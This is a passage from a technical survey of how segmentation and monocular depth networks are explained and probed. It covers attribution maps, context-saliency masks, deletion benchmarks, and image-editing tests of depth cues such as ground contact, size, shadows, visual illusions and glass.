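$$L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k\Big)$$

The symbol ⊙ means cell-by-cell multiplication. In the example, cell 4 now gets 2 × 4 = 8 and the left-hand car gets 0. This method is called Seg-HiRes-Grad CAM. *Leveraging CAM Algorithms for Explaining Medical Semantic Segmentation* (Rheude, Wirtz and colleagues, 2024) adapted it from HiResCAM, an earlier method for classifiers.

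*Seg-XRes-CAM* (Hasany, Petitjean and Mériaudeau, 2023) makes the resolution adjustable. It pools the gradients within windows, using either the mean or the maximum, then enlarges the result to the size of the feature map. A window of one cell gives the elementwise formula, and mean pooling over the whole map gives Seg-Grad-CAM.

The evidence that these maps are better is mostly visual. In a Cityscapes image, Seg-Grad-CAM for the car class highlighted parts of the sky, trees and street, while the map from Rheude and colleagues covered only cars. They consider their map more accurate, but if their U-Net uses the street to recognise cars, the map leaves out pixels that the prediction depends on.

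Hasany and colleagues made a somewhat stronger comparison, using RISE, a method that needs no gradients. RISE covers the image with random masks (2,000 in this case) and averages them, giving more weight to masks that leave the prediction nearly unchanged. Its maps looked more like those of Seg-XRes-CAM than those of Seg-Grad-CAM, again judged by eye. They also blanked out everything that Seg-XRes-CAM had not highlighted and ran the network again. On their sample images, max pooling left more of the image visible, and the network reproduced more of its original segmentation. Mean pooling sometimes left too little for the network to find the object. They concluded that the maps tend to be too fine to be a sufficient explanation.

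Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe (2025), in *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation*, examined the formulas for these maps. For a U-Net trained on driving scenes, the averaged map for road markings showed nearly every pixel contributing. Removing the average fixed how the map looked, but they also wanted a map's values to add up to the score it explains, a property they call conservativeness. Suppose the score in the car example is exactly 2 × 4 − 1 × 2 = 6. The elementwise map adds up to 6 before ReLU and 8 after it, because ReLU removes the evidence against the class. The averaged map adds up to 3 before ReLU and 4 after it.

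Even without ReLU, the elementwise sum matches the score only if a first-order approximation of the remaining layers is exact, which Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues do not expect of a U-Net. Constant terms in those layers are enough to make the sum differ from the score. The researchers had hoped to compare networks that received 1, 3 or 25 spectral channels, but without conservativeness, the same value could mean different things in different networks' maps. They eventually set attribution maps aside and studied the activations and weights of particular layers.

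### The smallest context that preserves a label

Grid saliency, the method of Hoyer and colleagues, uses the network's response to edited images. It keeps the object intact, replaces the surroundings with a constant colour, and searches for the smallest amount of context that must return before the network is as confident of the object's label as it was originally. With *M* again for the object's pixels, the search minimises

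$$\lambda \sum_p m_p + \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{(i,j)\in M}\max\big(f^c_{ij}(x) - f^c_{ij}(x_m),\, 0\big)$$

The mask value $m_p$ lies between 0 (context pixel *p* has the constant colour) and 1 (it has its original colour), and $x_m$ is the resulting image. The network's output for class *c* at pixel (*i*, *j*) is $f^c_{ij}$. The first term, weighted by λ, penalizes the amount of context the mask keeps. The second penalizes lost confidence inside the object, averaged over its |*M*| pixels. If the object alone is enough to maintain that confidence, the best mask keeps no context.

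The search starts with every mask value at 0.5 and adjusts the values by gradient descent for 80 or 100 steps. The masks are coarse, 16 by 32 cells for a Cityscapes image, because with fine masks the search can produce tiny patterns that change the output but mean nothing to a person.

Hoyer and colleagues tested grid saliency on images where they knew the right answer. They placed handwritten digits on backgrounds whose upper and lower halves had different textures. In the biased training sets, one digit always appeared with a particular texture in one half of its background. A U-Net trained on these images segmented that digit less well on unbiased images, which confirmed that it relied on the texture. Grid saliency placed more than 90% of its context importance in the half with that texture. Three gradient methods placed about 50% there, as expected by chance.

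This is better evidence than a plausible heatmap, though the task was easy in that the texture filled half the image and the mask had only 4 by 4 cells.

On Cityscapes, the researchers applied grid saliency to a DeepLabv3+ network and added up which classes the important context belonged to. For riders, most of the background around them was road, vegetation and buildings, but the importance shifted towards bicycles. Errors had a different pattern from correct labels:

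| True class | Predicted class | Importance on bicycles | Importance on buildings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rider | Rider | 22% | 11% |
| Rider | Person | 10% | 24% |
| Person | Person | 3% | 22% |
| Person | Rider | 18% | 13% |

The network seems to use a nearby bicycle to tell a rider from a pedestrian. But some of the difference may come from the scenes, since pedestrians mislabelled as riders may stand near bicycles more often. The same doubt applies to poles mislabelled as vegetation, for which 63% of the importance fell on vegetation. The evidence is clearer in a photograph of a cow on a road. The network labelled the cow as a horse, and grid saliency highlighted the road. When Hoyer and colleagues removed the context, the label changed to cow.

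A mask of this kind shows context that is enough to preserve the prediction, which may differ from the context the network used in the full image. If a bicycle or a cycle path alone would preserve the label "rider", the smallest mask keeps only the smaller of the two. The formula also does not count rises in confidence, so context that lowers confidence in a label will not appear in that label's map.

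### Which pixels a depth network needs

For depth there is no class score to explain, only a map of distances. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, looked for the smallest set of pixels from which a depth network still gives nearly the same depth map. Searching for the mask directly, one image at a time, gave noisy results. They therefore trained a second network, *G*, to produce the mask, while leaving the depth network *N* frozen:

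$$\min_G\; \ell\big(N(x),\, N(x \odot G(x))\big) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_p G(x)_p$$

*G* receives the image *x* and outputs a value from 0 to 1 for each of its *n* pixels. *N* then receives the image multiplied by these values. The term ℓ measures how much the new depth map differs from the original in depth, slope and surface orientation. A larger λ makes *G* keep fewer pixels.

Hu and colleagues tested how much the missing pixels mattered by rounding each mask so that every pixel was either kept or dropped, then measuring depth error on NYU-v2, a standard dataset of indoor scenes.

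| λ | Share of pixels kept | Depth error (root mean square, metres) |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | 100% | 0.555 |
| 1 | 92.0% | 0.568 |
| 3 | 58.9% | 0.668 |
| 5 | 36.1% | 0.758 |
| 6 | 21.5% | 0.882 |

They describe the accuracy from sparse pixels as similar to that from the whole image. That seems generous for λ = 5, the setting they used for their analysis, where the error is 37% higher. Still, the network produced a usable depth map from just over a third of the image.

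The masks kept many edges, but not always the strongest ones. In one room, the mask dropped a strong edge along the bottom of a cabinet but kept a weaker one where the cabinet met the wall. In another, it kept the faint line between a bed and the floor. Outdoors, in the KITTI driving dataset, it kept a guard rail and dropped the white line painted on the road. Hu and colleagues suggest that the network selects edges that reveal the geometry of the scene, and a painted line does not mark a change of surface. The selection mattered, since using an ordinary edge map as the mask gave worse depth estimates.

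The masks also covered the interiors of objects, especially small ones. The researchers conjecture that the network recognises these objects and uses their size to judge distance. In outdoor scenes, almost every mask highlighted the area around the vanishing point, where parallel lines appear to meet. This could be because the vanishing point is a strong perspective cue. Training may also explain it, since errors in metres tend to be largest far away and the loss gives these errors more weight.

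The network may still use a pixel that the mask leaves out. The white line, for example, may help when the whole image is present but become redundant once the guard rail is in the mask. The penalty for each included pixel also favours thin features. An edge covers far fewer pixels than a wall, so *G* will tend to include edges wherever an edge and a surface carry the same information.

A more awkward problem is that *G*, the network trained to draw the mask, can also draw new outlines in the image by choosing which pixels to drop. Every dropped pixel takes the average colour, because the inputs are normalised so that zero is the average. Training rewards any outline that helps *N* recover the original depth, and *G*, with 25.3 million adjustable weights, may have learned to draw some. Rounding the masks removes the information in their intermediate values but leaves their shapes intact.

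### Testing maps by deletion

Until recently, researchers compared attribution maps for segmentation mainly by looking at them. In March 2026, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues published a benchmark that deletes the highlighted pixels and measures the effect (*Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*). It uses PASCAL VOC 2012 and SBD, a larger set of labels for photographs from the same collection. It tests three pretrained networks: DeepLabV3 and an FCN, both with a ResNet-50 encoder, and LRASPP, a lighter design with a MobileNetV3 encoder.

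For each image, *M* is the region that human annotators gave to the most frequent object class. The network's confidence *s* is the average probability of that class over *M*. The benchmark then calculates two relative drops:

$$\mathrm{TDD} = \frac{s(x) - s(x_{\text{in}})}{s(x)}, \qquad \mathrm{ODD} = \frac{s(x) - s(x_{\text{out}})}{s(x)}$$

The benchmark creates $x_{\text{in}}$ by taking the 20% of pixels inside *M* that the attribution map ranks highest and replacing them with a mean colour. It creates $x_{\text{out}}$ the same way, using the top 20% outside *M*. If confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after deletion inside the object, the target deletion drop (TDD) is 0.375. (The original formulas add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero.) A good map has a high TDD and an off-target deletion drop (ODD) near zero, since a large ODD in either direction counts as leakage.

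Sakib and colleagues compared four methods. Two were gradient methods, Seg-Grad-CAM and an elementwise version corresponding to Seg-XRes-CAM. The third, an occlusion map, covers one region of a fixed grid at a time and records the fall in *s*. The fourth is their own combination of the elementwise map $A_g$ and the occlusion map $A_r$, called Dual-Evidence Attribution (DEA):

$$A = \alpha A_g(1 + \beta A_r) + (1-\alpha)A_r$$

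With their settings of α = 0.65 and β = 0.35, a pixel that scores 1 on both maps gets about 1.23. A pixel that scores 1 on the gradient map and 0 on the occlusion map gets 0.65, and the reverse gets 0.35.

The occlusion map had the highest TDD and the smallest absolute ODD. The elementwise gradient map was the fastest and the most stable, meaning it changed least when the researchers added noise to the image, blurred or flipped it, or altered its brightness or contrast. DEA fell between them. Its TDD was higher than the elementwise map's in all 11 runs on SBD and all 6 on VOC, and higher than Seg-Grad-CAM's in all 9 comparisons on SBD and all 6 on VOC. These runs share networks and images, so they are not independent, and the paper has no significance tests.

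The occlusion map had an advantage in this comparison because it ranks regions by how much *s* falls when they are covered, and TDD covers the top-ranked pixels and measures the fall in *s*. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite-image classifiers, argues that tests of this kind share the limitations of occlusion methods. Stability alone is also weak evidence that a map is good, since a map that only traced the edges in a photograph would be very stable too.

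Insertion, the reverse test, gave a different order. It starts from an image of uniform mean colour and puts the top-ranked object pixels back. The benchmark's appendix lists the average gain in confidence, with the standard deviation across runs:

| Method | SBD | VOC |
|---|---|---|
| Seg-Grad-CAM | 0.281 ± 0.196 | 0.123 ± 0.094 |
| Elementwise gradients | 0.226 ± 0.199 | 0.060 ± 0.009 |
| Occlusion map | 0.097 ± 0.037 | 0.031 ± 0.013 |
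| DEA | 0.114 ± 0.047 | 0.074 ± 0.017 |

The method that won the deletion test came last in the insertion test on both datasets. Sakib and colleagues explain that insertion favours broad maps, and they treat it as a secondary diagnostic. That is reasonable, but which method counts as most faithful still depends on the intervention chosen. Their tests also use a single cut-off of 20%. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, removes or restores patches one by one and measures the area under the whole confidence curve, which depends less on any one threshold.

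### Context counted as leakage

The off-target test assumes that a good map marks an object's surroundings as unimportant. This is reasonable if the network recognises objects without using their surroundings. The planted textures and the cow on the road show that some networks do use them, and object-removal experiments give further evidence of this.

Suppose a network is 80% confident of a car, partly because of the road beneath it. One map correctly ranks the road as the most important region outside the car. Deleting the road lowers confidence to 60%, so ODD is 0.25. Another map wrongly ranks the sky highest, deleting the sky has no effect, and ODD is 0. The benchmark therefore rates the second map as better. *Rethinking Explainer Trust* (2025), a position paper about image classifiers, argues that attribution maps should reflect the basis of a decision rather than outline objects. *TransUNet-GradCAM*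 (2025) also compared its maps with the true outlines of foot ulcers, and the overlap was tiny for both Grad-CAM (0.011) and a method based on attention weights (0.053). These scores show that the maps outline the ulcers poorly, but they are little evidence of whether the maps explain the predictions poorly.

This helps explain an odd result in Sakib and colleagues' appendix. The elementwise map had an average absolute ODD of 0.982 on VOC, almost all of it from DeepLabV3, which scored about 2.565, compared with about 0.265 for the FCN and 0.116 for LRASPP. Confidence cannot fall by more than 100%, so a value above 1 means that deletion raised it. In at least some images, covering part of the surroundings must have made the network more than three and a half times as confident of the correct class, from a starting probability below 0.3. Those surroundings had been misleading the network, as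 the road did with the cow. The benchmark penalises a map for highlighting them, even though the prediction does depend on them.

The occlusion map's low ODD is some evidence in the benchmark's favour. The map ranks outside regions by how much confidence falls when they are occluded, so its ODD should have been high if these networks relied heavily on helpful context. They may not have; the original FCN, for example, relied mostly on the objects themselves.

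The two drops also come from deletions of very different sizes. If an object fills 10% of an image, the inside test covers 2% of the image and the outside test covers 18%, nine times as much. The benchmark's leakage ratio compares the drops without adjusting for this difference.

Deletion creates images unlike anything in the training data, such as photographs with sharp-edged patches of mean colour or a car missing a fifth of its pixels. When confidence falls, the network may have lost information it needed, or it may have responded to the patch. The shape of the patches also depends on the map, since a coarse map removes large blocks, while a fine one can leave many small holes whose contents the network might infer from neighbouring pixels. Two maps can therefore get different scores for reasons unrelated to how accurately they show which pixels the prediction depends on.

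The constant colour in grid saliency and the dropped pixels in the depth study by Hu and colleagues can both produce images unlike those the network was trained on. For classifiers, some researchers fill the gap with plausible content from a generative model, as Hoyer and colleagues note. This keeps the image more natural, but the result then depends on what the model generates. ROAR (remove and retrain) instead retrains the network on images without the top-ranked pixels. The altered images then resemble the training images, but the retrained network is different from the one being explained.

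### Maps from networks with random weights

A simpler check is whether the map depends on the network at all. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes two versions that Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed for classifiers in 2018. One replaces the trained weights with random values, and the other trains a network on shuffled labels. In both cases the map should change substantially. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

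Segmentation research has mostly relied on results from classifiers. Schorr, Goodarzi and colleagues (2021), who present the visualisation toolbox *Neuroscope*, explicitly assume that a favourable result for plain gradient maps also holds for segmentation. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues (2025) cite the classifier results in which Grad-CAM passed and guided backpropagation, another gradient method, failed. They caution that an oversized network may have layers that contribute little to the output, and that randomising those layers can rightly leave the map unchanged. The 2026 benchmark by Sakib and colleagues includes neither check.

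For depth, Hu and colleagues found that four trained networks gave very similar masks, and took this as a sign that their method was reliable. The similarity could also mean that the masks depend mainly on the photograph and on the penalty for each pixel kept, but two results count against this. Changing the loss used to train the depth network changed the masks, which emphasized object surfaces more once the loss included slopes. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which also finds masks that preserve a network's output, ran the random-weights check on a classifier with 100 ImageNet photographs. Its masks can look like edge drawings, yet those for the trained and the random network had an average IoU of only 0.042 and a correlation of 0.278. Its method is different enough that this result may not apply to a network that produces masks, such as *G*.

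The digit experiment by Hoyer and colleagues is a stricter version of the shuffled-label check, because the expected change in the map is known in advance. They trained networks with and without the planted texture, which should make one half of the image important, and compared the resulting maps. A depth dataset with a planted cue would allow the same test of *G*'s masks.

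## Edited images: which cues depth networks use

Hu and colleagues conjectured that a depth network recognises small objects and judges their distance by their size. Their masks cannot test this, because a pixel on a car may matter because it shows the car's size, its position in the frame or its shading. A researcher can separate these possibilities by editing the photograph, for example by shrinking the car without moving it and checking whether the predicted distance changes.

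Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How Do Neural Networks See Depth in Single Images?*, took a list of cues from research on human vision and considered which could matter in the KITTI driving dataset.

| Cue | How it indicates distance | Expected role in KITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the frame | Objects on the ground appear closer to the horizon when they are farther away | Likely |
| Apparent size | Farther objects look smaller | Likely |
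| Occlusion | A nearer object hides part of a farther one (this gives order, not distance) | Less relevant for obstacles |
| Linear perspective | Parallel lines converge | Less relevant for obstacles |
| Shading | Surfaces that face the light look brighter | Less relevant for obstacles |
| Texture density | Distant surfaces look finer-grained | Image resolution too low |
| Focus blur | Objects in front of or behind the focal plane look blurred | Image resolution too low |
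| Aerial perspective | Over kilometres, contrast falls and colours turn bluish | Distances too short |

*DepthCues* (2024) uses probes to test large pretrained models for six of these cues, all except focus blur and aerial perspective.

### Distance from height in the frame and from size

The two likely cues follow from the geometry of a camera that looks level along a flat road. Let *f* be its focal length in pixels and *Y* its height above the road. A point on the road at distance *Z* appears *y* pixels below the centre of the image. The triangle with sides *f* and *y* inside the camera has the same shape as the triangle with sides *Z* and *Y* outside it, so *y*/*f* = *Y*/*Z* and

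$$Z = \frac{fY}{y}$$

If an object of height *H* stands at that point, its top is *Y* − *H* below the camera and appears *f*(*Y* − *H*)/*Z* pixels below the centre. Subtracting this from *y* gives the object's height in the image, *h* = *fH*/*Z*, and therefore

$$Z = \frac{fH}{h}$$

The first formula works for any object but needs a flat road and a known camera position. The second needs the object's real height.

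Suppose *f* is 720 pixels, the camera is 1.65 metres above the road, and a car touches the road 60 pixels below the centre of the image. The first formula gives 720 × 1.65 / 60 = 19.8 metres. If the car is 1.5 metres tall, it spans 54.5 pixels in the image, and the second formula also gives 19.8 metres. The two cues agree in ordinary photographs, so we cannot tell which one a network uses from its accuracy on them.

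The two cues give different distances when the camera tilts, because tilting shifts the car's vertical position in the image but hardly changes its apparent size. An upward tilt of about a quarter of a degree moves the whole scene down by 3 pixels. The car now touches the road at *y* = 63, and the uncorrected formula gives 18.9 metres. A downward tilt of the same size gives *y* = 57 and 20.8 metres. These errors are about 5%, but they grow with distance. For a car at 59.4 metres, where *y* is 20, the downward tilt gives 69.9 metres, an error of 18%.

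A network could correct for tilt by locating the horizon. If the horizon lies at $y_h$, the formula becomes $Z = fY/(y - y_h)$. The network could find the horizon from the vanishing point, which almost every outdoor mask from Hu and colleagues highlighted.

### Pasted cars

Van Dijk and de Croon tested four networks published in 2017 and 2018, including MonoDepth, the best known. They cut cars out of KITTI photographs and pasted them into free spaces in others, such as an empty lane. Each car started at its original size and position, defined as relative distance 1, and they then increased the distance to 3 in steps of 0.1. At relative distance 2, a car that originally touched the road 60 pixels below the horizon touches it 30 pixels below and is half as tall.

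The experiment used three sets of images. In the control set, the cars' size and position changed together. In another set, only their position changed, and in the third, only their size changed. The researchers averaged the predicted depth over a flat part of each car's front or rear so that the car's predicted length would not affect the result.

In the control set, three of the four networks gave distances close to the expected ones, and the fourth overestimated them. When only the position changed, all four still roughly followed the distance, though three, including MonoDepth, overestimated it somewhat and one underestimated it. When only the size changed, none predicted any change in distance.

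The size-only images could depict real scenes. A car shrunk to half its size in the image, with the same ground contact point, looks exactly like a car physically half as large at the original distance, and for such a car the networks' answer would be right. The experiment therefore shows that position outweighs size when the two cues conflict, but it doesn't rule out that size contributes when they agree. MonoDepth's predictions varied more once size no longer matched position, which suggests that size has some effect.

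Height in the frame may be a more dependable depth cue than size. In *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models*, Zou and Marttinen (2026) found that eleven models were misled by both cues, but usually more by height. In photographs with clear differences, the lower of two objects was closer in 76.3% of pairs, while the larger was closer in only 58.1%.

### Tilted cameras

MonoDepth corrects only partly for camera tilt, which changes an object's height in the frame. KITTI photographs already contain some tilt because the car moves on its suspension and roads slope. Van Dijk and de Croon found the true horizon in each photograph from laser measurements, and the predicted horizon by fitting a line to the predicted road surface and extending it to infinite distance. Plotting the predicted horizon against the true one would give a slope of 1 for a network that corrected fully and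 0 for one that made no correction. MonoDepth's slope was 0.60.

Errors in the laser horizon could have lowered that number, and the true horizon varied by only about 10 pixels either way. The researchers therefore ran a second test, cropping each photograph at seven heights, up to 30 pixels above or below the centre, to imitate a tilt of 2 to 3 degrees. Van Dijk and de Croon report a slope of 0.71 for MonoDepth in an earlier version of the paper, which covers only that network. The other three networks also underestimated the shift, and all four underestimated sideways roll when the crops were rotated by up to 10 degrees.

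When a tilt moves the scene by 10 pixels, a slope of 0.71 leaves about 3 pixels uncorrected. If the same fraction applies to obstacles, this gives the 5% error in the example above. Predicted distances to obstacles changed with the crop. Cropping moves a car to a different row of the input but keeps its distance from the horizon the same, so the networks seem to rely partly on the row itself. A convolutional network can get some information about the row from zero padding.

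A different mounting height should cause a larger error. If a network that has learned *Y* = 1.65 metres is moved to a van with its camera at 2.2 metres, it would place everything on the road at three quarters of its true distance. *GenDepth* (2023) tested such changes for cameras on ground vehicles. The height cue predicted most but not all of the loss in accuracy, so the model must also have used other cues. Changes that affected only the horizontal appearance of the image did not reduce accuracy.

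### The fridge on the road

When van Dijk and de Croon pasted a fridge and a dog onto the road, MonoDepth's depth map showed flat road in their place. The height formula should work for any object, since it needs only the point where the object meets the ground. The researchers then looked for what the car had that the fridge and the dog lacked.

Colour mattered little, since converting the photographs to greyscale raised the absolute relative error only from 0.124 to 0.130. Replacing each object with the average colour of its class, which removes all texture, raised it to 0.244. Using unrealistic flat colours instead gave a lower error of 0.192, so contrast between neighbouring regions probably matters more than whether the colours are realistic.

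MonoDepth could also detect objects without familiar shapes. It detected triangles pasted into images, and their predicted distance seemed to depend on the position of their lowest point. It still detected a car when everything inside the car's outline was removed. When the bottom edge was removed, it detected only the sides, as two thin objects.

The first version of the paper concluded that an object needs a strong edge at the ground to be detected. The later version tested this by varying the brightness and thickness of the bottom edge over 60 backgrounds. A black edge at least 13 pixels thick brought the average distance error below 10%, measured against a shape with realistic texture. A white edge failed despite having similar contrast with the road. Nearly every car in KITTI has a dark shadow beneath it, and the network seems to have learned to use that shadow as a cue. When the researchers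 added a shadow under the fridge and the dog, MonoDepth detected both, although it detected the fridge only up to the gap between its doors.

### What an edit can establish

An edit that changes only one cue can show that the output depends on that cue. In the shadow experiment, for example, adding the shadow was enough to make a missing object appear. But pasting cars into images can't show how MonoDepth computes depth from a cue, because many different computations would give the same result. MonoDepth might measure the row of the lowest dark edge and convert it directly into a distance, or it might first estimate the depth of the road and then copy the value at the contact point to the whole object.

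Pasting cars into images, like deleting pixels, can make the images unnatural, because the cars can have sharp borders and the wrong lighting. The control set partly addresses this problem, since its cars have the same defects and three of the networks handled them well. But it doesn't remove the conflict between the cues, which is also unnatural. The problem is worse for the flat-colour images, which look like nothing in the training data. Some of the rise in error may come from that unfamiliarity rather than from the loss of texture as a depth cue. The cropped photographs are the safest of these edits, since every pixel in them is real.

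Van Dijk and de Croon could not say why the networks behave this way. They suggest that the training images may vary too little, or that convolutional networks may be poorly suited to using size because they respond the same way to a pattern when it is shifted but not when it is rescaled.

### Newer networks

The blog post *How Do Vision Transformers See Depth in Single Images?* repeats the tests on DPT, the Dense Prediction Transformer. The contact point is still an important cue for DPT, but less so than for MonoDepth, and the size of a familiar object also contributes. DPT corrects better for tilt and detects the fridge even without a shadow. According to the post, DPT's larger and more varied pretraining set could explain the improvement just as well as its architecture. The version tested also has a convolutional front end, so this is not a clean comparison of transformers with convolutions.

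Depth networks still handle camera roll poorly. *Breaking the Horizontal Prior* (2026) rotated the images in five benchmarks and found that, on KITTI, only methods that first level the horizon remained stable. Without levelling, accuracy recovered somewhat near 90 degrees, which is also more common in the training data than nearby angles. This suggests that the problem is at least partly due to the range of orientations in the training data.

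In *Towards Explainability in Monocular Depth Estimation* (2023), Arampatzakis, Pavlidis and colleagues tested relative size alone, using 23,800 computer-generated images of black cylinders on a white background. On average, about 77% of object pixels had a predicted depth within a factor of 1.25 of the truth. The first three versions of MiDaS, a network trained on a mixture of datasets, reached 85%. Training data mattered, since DenseDepth did well when trained on indoor scenes but was among the worst when trained on KITTI.

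These percentages are hard to interpret because Arampatzakis and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the predictions before scoring them. If an image contains two objects and the network gives each a uniform depth, a separate fit for that image can make any two different predicted values match the true depths. This works even if the network gets the order of the objects wrong, unless the fit rules out a negative scale.

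Other edits target texture. Bae, Moon and Im (2022), in *Deep Digging into the Generalization of Self-Supervised Monocular Depth Estimation*, compared networks that learn depth from video without depth labels. They turned the 697 KITTI test photographs into watercolours, which smooth texture, and pencil sketches, which remove most of it. A third set used style transfer, which replaces the texture with that of another image. The absolute relative errors were:

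| Network | Original | Watercolour | Pencil sketch | Style transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monodepth2 (convolutional) | 0.115 | 0.170 | 0.196 | 0.435 |
| PackNet-SfM (convolutional) | 0.111 | 0.174 | 0.204 | 0.379 |
| R-MSFM6 (convolutional) | 0.112 | 0.194 | 0.217 | 0.394 |
| Vision transformer | 0.118 | 0.152 | 0.174 | 0.378 |
| MonoFormer (hybrid) | 0.104 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.351 |

Bae and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks have a strong texture bias and transformers a strong shape bias. The watercolour and sketch results support such a difference, because the transformer was the least accurate of the five networks on the original photographs but beat all three convolutional networks on both kinds of edited image. The style-transfer results support it less well, since the transformer's error was practically the same as PackNet-SfM's and more than three times its own error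 on the originals. None of the edits makes shape and texture indicate different depths, so they measure robustness to changed texture rather than a preference between the two cues. In a follow-up, *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures* (2023), Bae, Hwang and Im attribute the texture bias to the locality of convolutions and the shape bias to self-attention. That is plausible, but the hybrid had the lowest error in every column of the table even though it also contains a convolutional encoder.

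### Painted depth

Photographs of illusions contain conflicting depth cues without any editing. In a photograph of a pit drawn in chalk on flat pavement, for example, the drawing's perspective and shading indicate a hole.

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, built a dataset of almost 3,000 scenes with five kinds of illusion: paintings on walls and floors, printed or drawn pictures, videos playing on screens, holograms, and mirrors. The test set has 617 real frames from 72 scenes, with depth measured by laser, but has no holograms or mirrors.

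Single-image networks did poorly. Depth Pro had an absolute relative error of 0.28 and Metric3D 0.34, while RAFT-Stereo, which compares the views from two cameras, had 0.04. A painted surface looks flat to a stereo network because the paint shifts between the two views as a flat surface should. Some of the difference comes from overall scale. After Yao and colleagues corrected scale and shift using the true depth, the errors fell to 0.09 for Depth Pro and 0.17 for Metric3D. Stereo does worse on transparent objects. On the Booster dataset, RAFT-Stereo's disparity, the shift between the two views, was off by more than 2 pixels for 68% of pixels in transparent regions and 13% elsewhere.

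Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2025), in *The 3D Mirage*, collected 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements and outlined each illusion by hand, leaving out any real objects on top of it. They also made four crops of each photograph that removed some of the surroundings. Their main score measures how sharply the predicted surface bends inside the outline, so a flat prediction scores near zero. One image scored about 861 with the illusion and about 54 after the illusion was edited out. Every depth model they tested scored between 460 and 2,083. In one road scene, Depth Anything V2, a depth foundation model built on DINOv2, predicted a flat road from the full photograph but obstacles from the crop. The surroundings had evidently helped it predict a flat surface.

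The score rescales the depth inside each outline before measuring the bends, so it cannot show how tall a false obstacle is. Lower scores are better, and a model that flattens everything also scores well. Nguyen and colleagues reduced the score of Depth Anything V2 from 995 to 59 by training about 4 million added weights, and the adapted model still ordered 96% of point pairs correctly on an ordinary benchmark. Retraining the encoder instead reduced the score to 28, but accuracy on that benchmark fell to 59%, not far above guessing.

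Illusions make more natural test images than photos with pasted cars, but less precise ones. A good street painting combines perspective, shading, occlusion and size, so if it fools a model, we learn that the model relies on pictorial cues but not which ones.

### Two depths behind glass

A pixel on a shop window can have two correct depths, one for the glass and one for a chair behind it, but depth networks output only one. In *Towards Ambiguity-Free Spatial Foundation Model*, Xu, Xue and colleagues (2025) found that filtering the photograph can change which depth a model outputs, without changing the model's weights. They extended the study in *One Scene, Two Depths* (2026).

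The filter is a Laplacian, which adds up the values of a pixel's four neighbours and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. It gives 0 wherever brightness is constant or changes steadily, and large values at sharp edges and fine detail. The researchers rescaled the result to the normal brightness range and gave it to the model in place of the photograph.

Their benchmark, MD-3k, has 3,161 photographs of scenes with glass, with one pair of points marked in each. Annotators recorded which point is closer on the glass and which is closer in the background. In 1,378 photographs the two orders conflict, so a model's answer shows whether it judged the depth of the glass or of the background. For example, if a window slants away to the right, the left point is closer on the glass, but a chair may stand behind the right point and a distant wall behind the left.

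| Model | Background order, ordinary photograph | Background order, filtered photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Depth Anything V2, large | 34.7% | 84.1% |
| Depth Anything V2, outdoor, small | 56.6% | 25.6% |
| Depth Anything V1, large | 95.2% | 86.4% |
| DPT | 89.8% | 44.8% |
| Depth Pro | 32.4% | 53.8% |
| Marigold | 60.4% | 57.7% |
| UniDepth-v2, large | 72.7% | 72.9% |

In the remaining cases the model followed the glass. The large version of Depth Anything V2 switched clearly from glass to background. When both layers had the same order, the model was still right 94.4% of the time, compared with 98.5% on ordinary photographs, so the filter had not simply scrambled or reversed its depth map. Blurring the photograph instead produced almost no switching, while three other filters that emphasise fine detail worked nearly as well as the Laplacian.

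The effect is far from general. Marigold and UniDepth-v2 hardly responded, while DPT and Depth Pro ended up near 50%, which looks more like losing a preference than switching to the other layer. Training data also affects the starting preference. Versions of Depth Anything V2 tuned on indoor scenes favour the glass, and versions tuned on outdoor scenes favour the background. Xu and colleagues point out that the training labels differ too, since a laser may pass through a window that another sensor detects.

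With the large Depth Anything V2, the depth maps from the ordinary and filtered photographs together gave the right order for both layers in 75.5% of all photographs. A single map used for both layers could reach at most 56.4%, because it must fail whenever the layers' orders conflict. In those conflicting cases the pair succeeded 52.2% of the time, against 25% for two random guesses. But the model's order matched the glass in 65.3% of ordinary photographs and the background in 84.1% of filtered ones. If these results were independent, both would occur in about 55% of cases, so the pair's success does not require coordination between the two maps.

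The 2025 paper describes the second map as hidden depth that the filter extracts from the model. The 2026 paper is more careful, stating that its pictures of the model's internal features are not evidence of separate depth layers. A simpler explanation is that the filter removes the faint tint and soft reflections that reveal the glass and leaves the sharp edges of the furniture behind it. The model would then be estimating the depth of a picture with hardly any glass in it. This fits one of the failures that Xu and colleagues report, in which the method can break down when the transparent surface has its own texture, because the filter cannot separate that texture from the detail behind it. It doesn't explain why DPT and the small outdoor model moved towards the glass instead.

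## Shape, texture, colour and context in segmentation networks

The best-known test of which cues a vision network uses comes from image classification. In 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave a cat's outline the skin texture of an elephant and recorded whether a classifier answered "cat" or "elephant". Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape (here, "cat") among those that match either the shape or the texture. ResNet-50 has a shape bias of 22%, compared with 96% for people, according to *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024).

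Images in which shape and texture conflict are harder to make for segmentation than for classification. A street scene contains many objects, and each would need its own misleading texture. Shuffling image patches, a common way to remove shape when testing classifiers, also destroys the layout that the network has to label. If the task is only to outline the object, a cat with elephant skin presents no conflict, because its shape and texture cover the same pixels.

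### Networks trained on one cue at a time

Mütze, Grabowsky and colleagues (2024), in *On the Influence of Shape, Texture and Color for Learning Semantic Segmentation*, made versions of a dataset that each keep only some of the cues, which avoids conflicts between cues. They trained a separate network on each version and tested all the networks on ordinary photographs (in greyscale for networks trained without colour).

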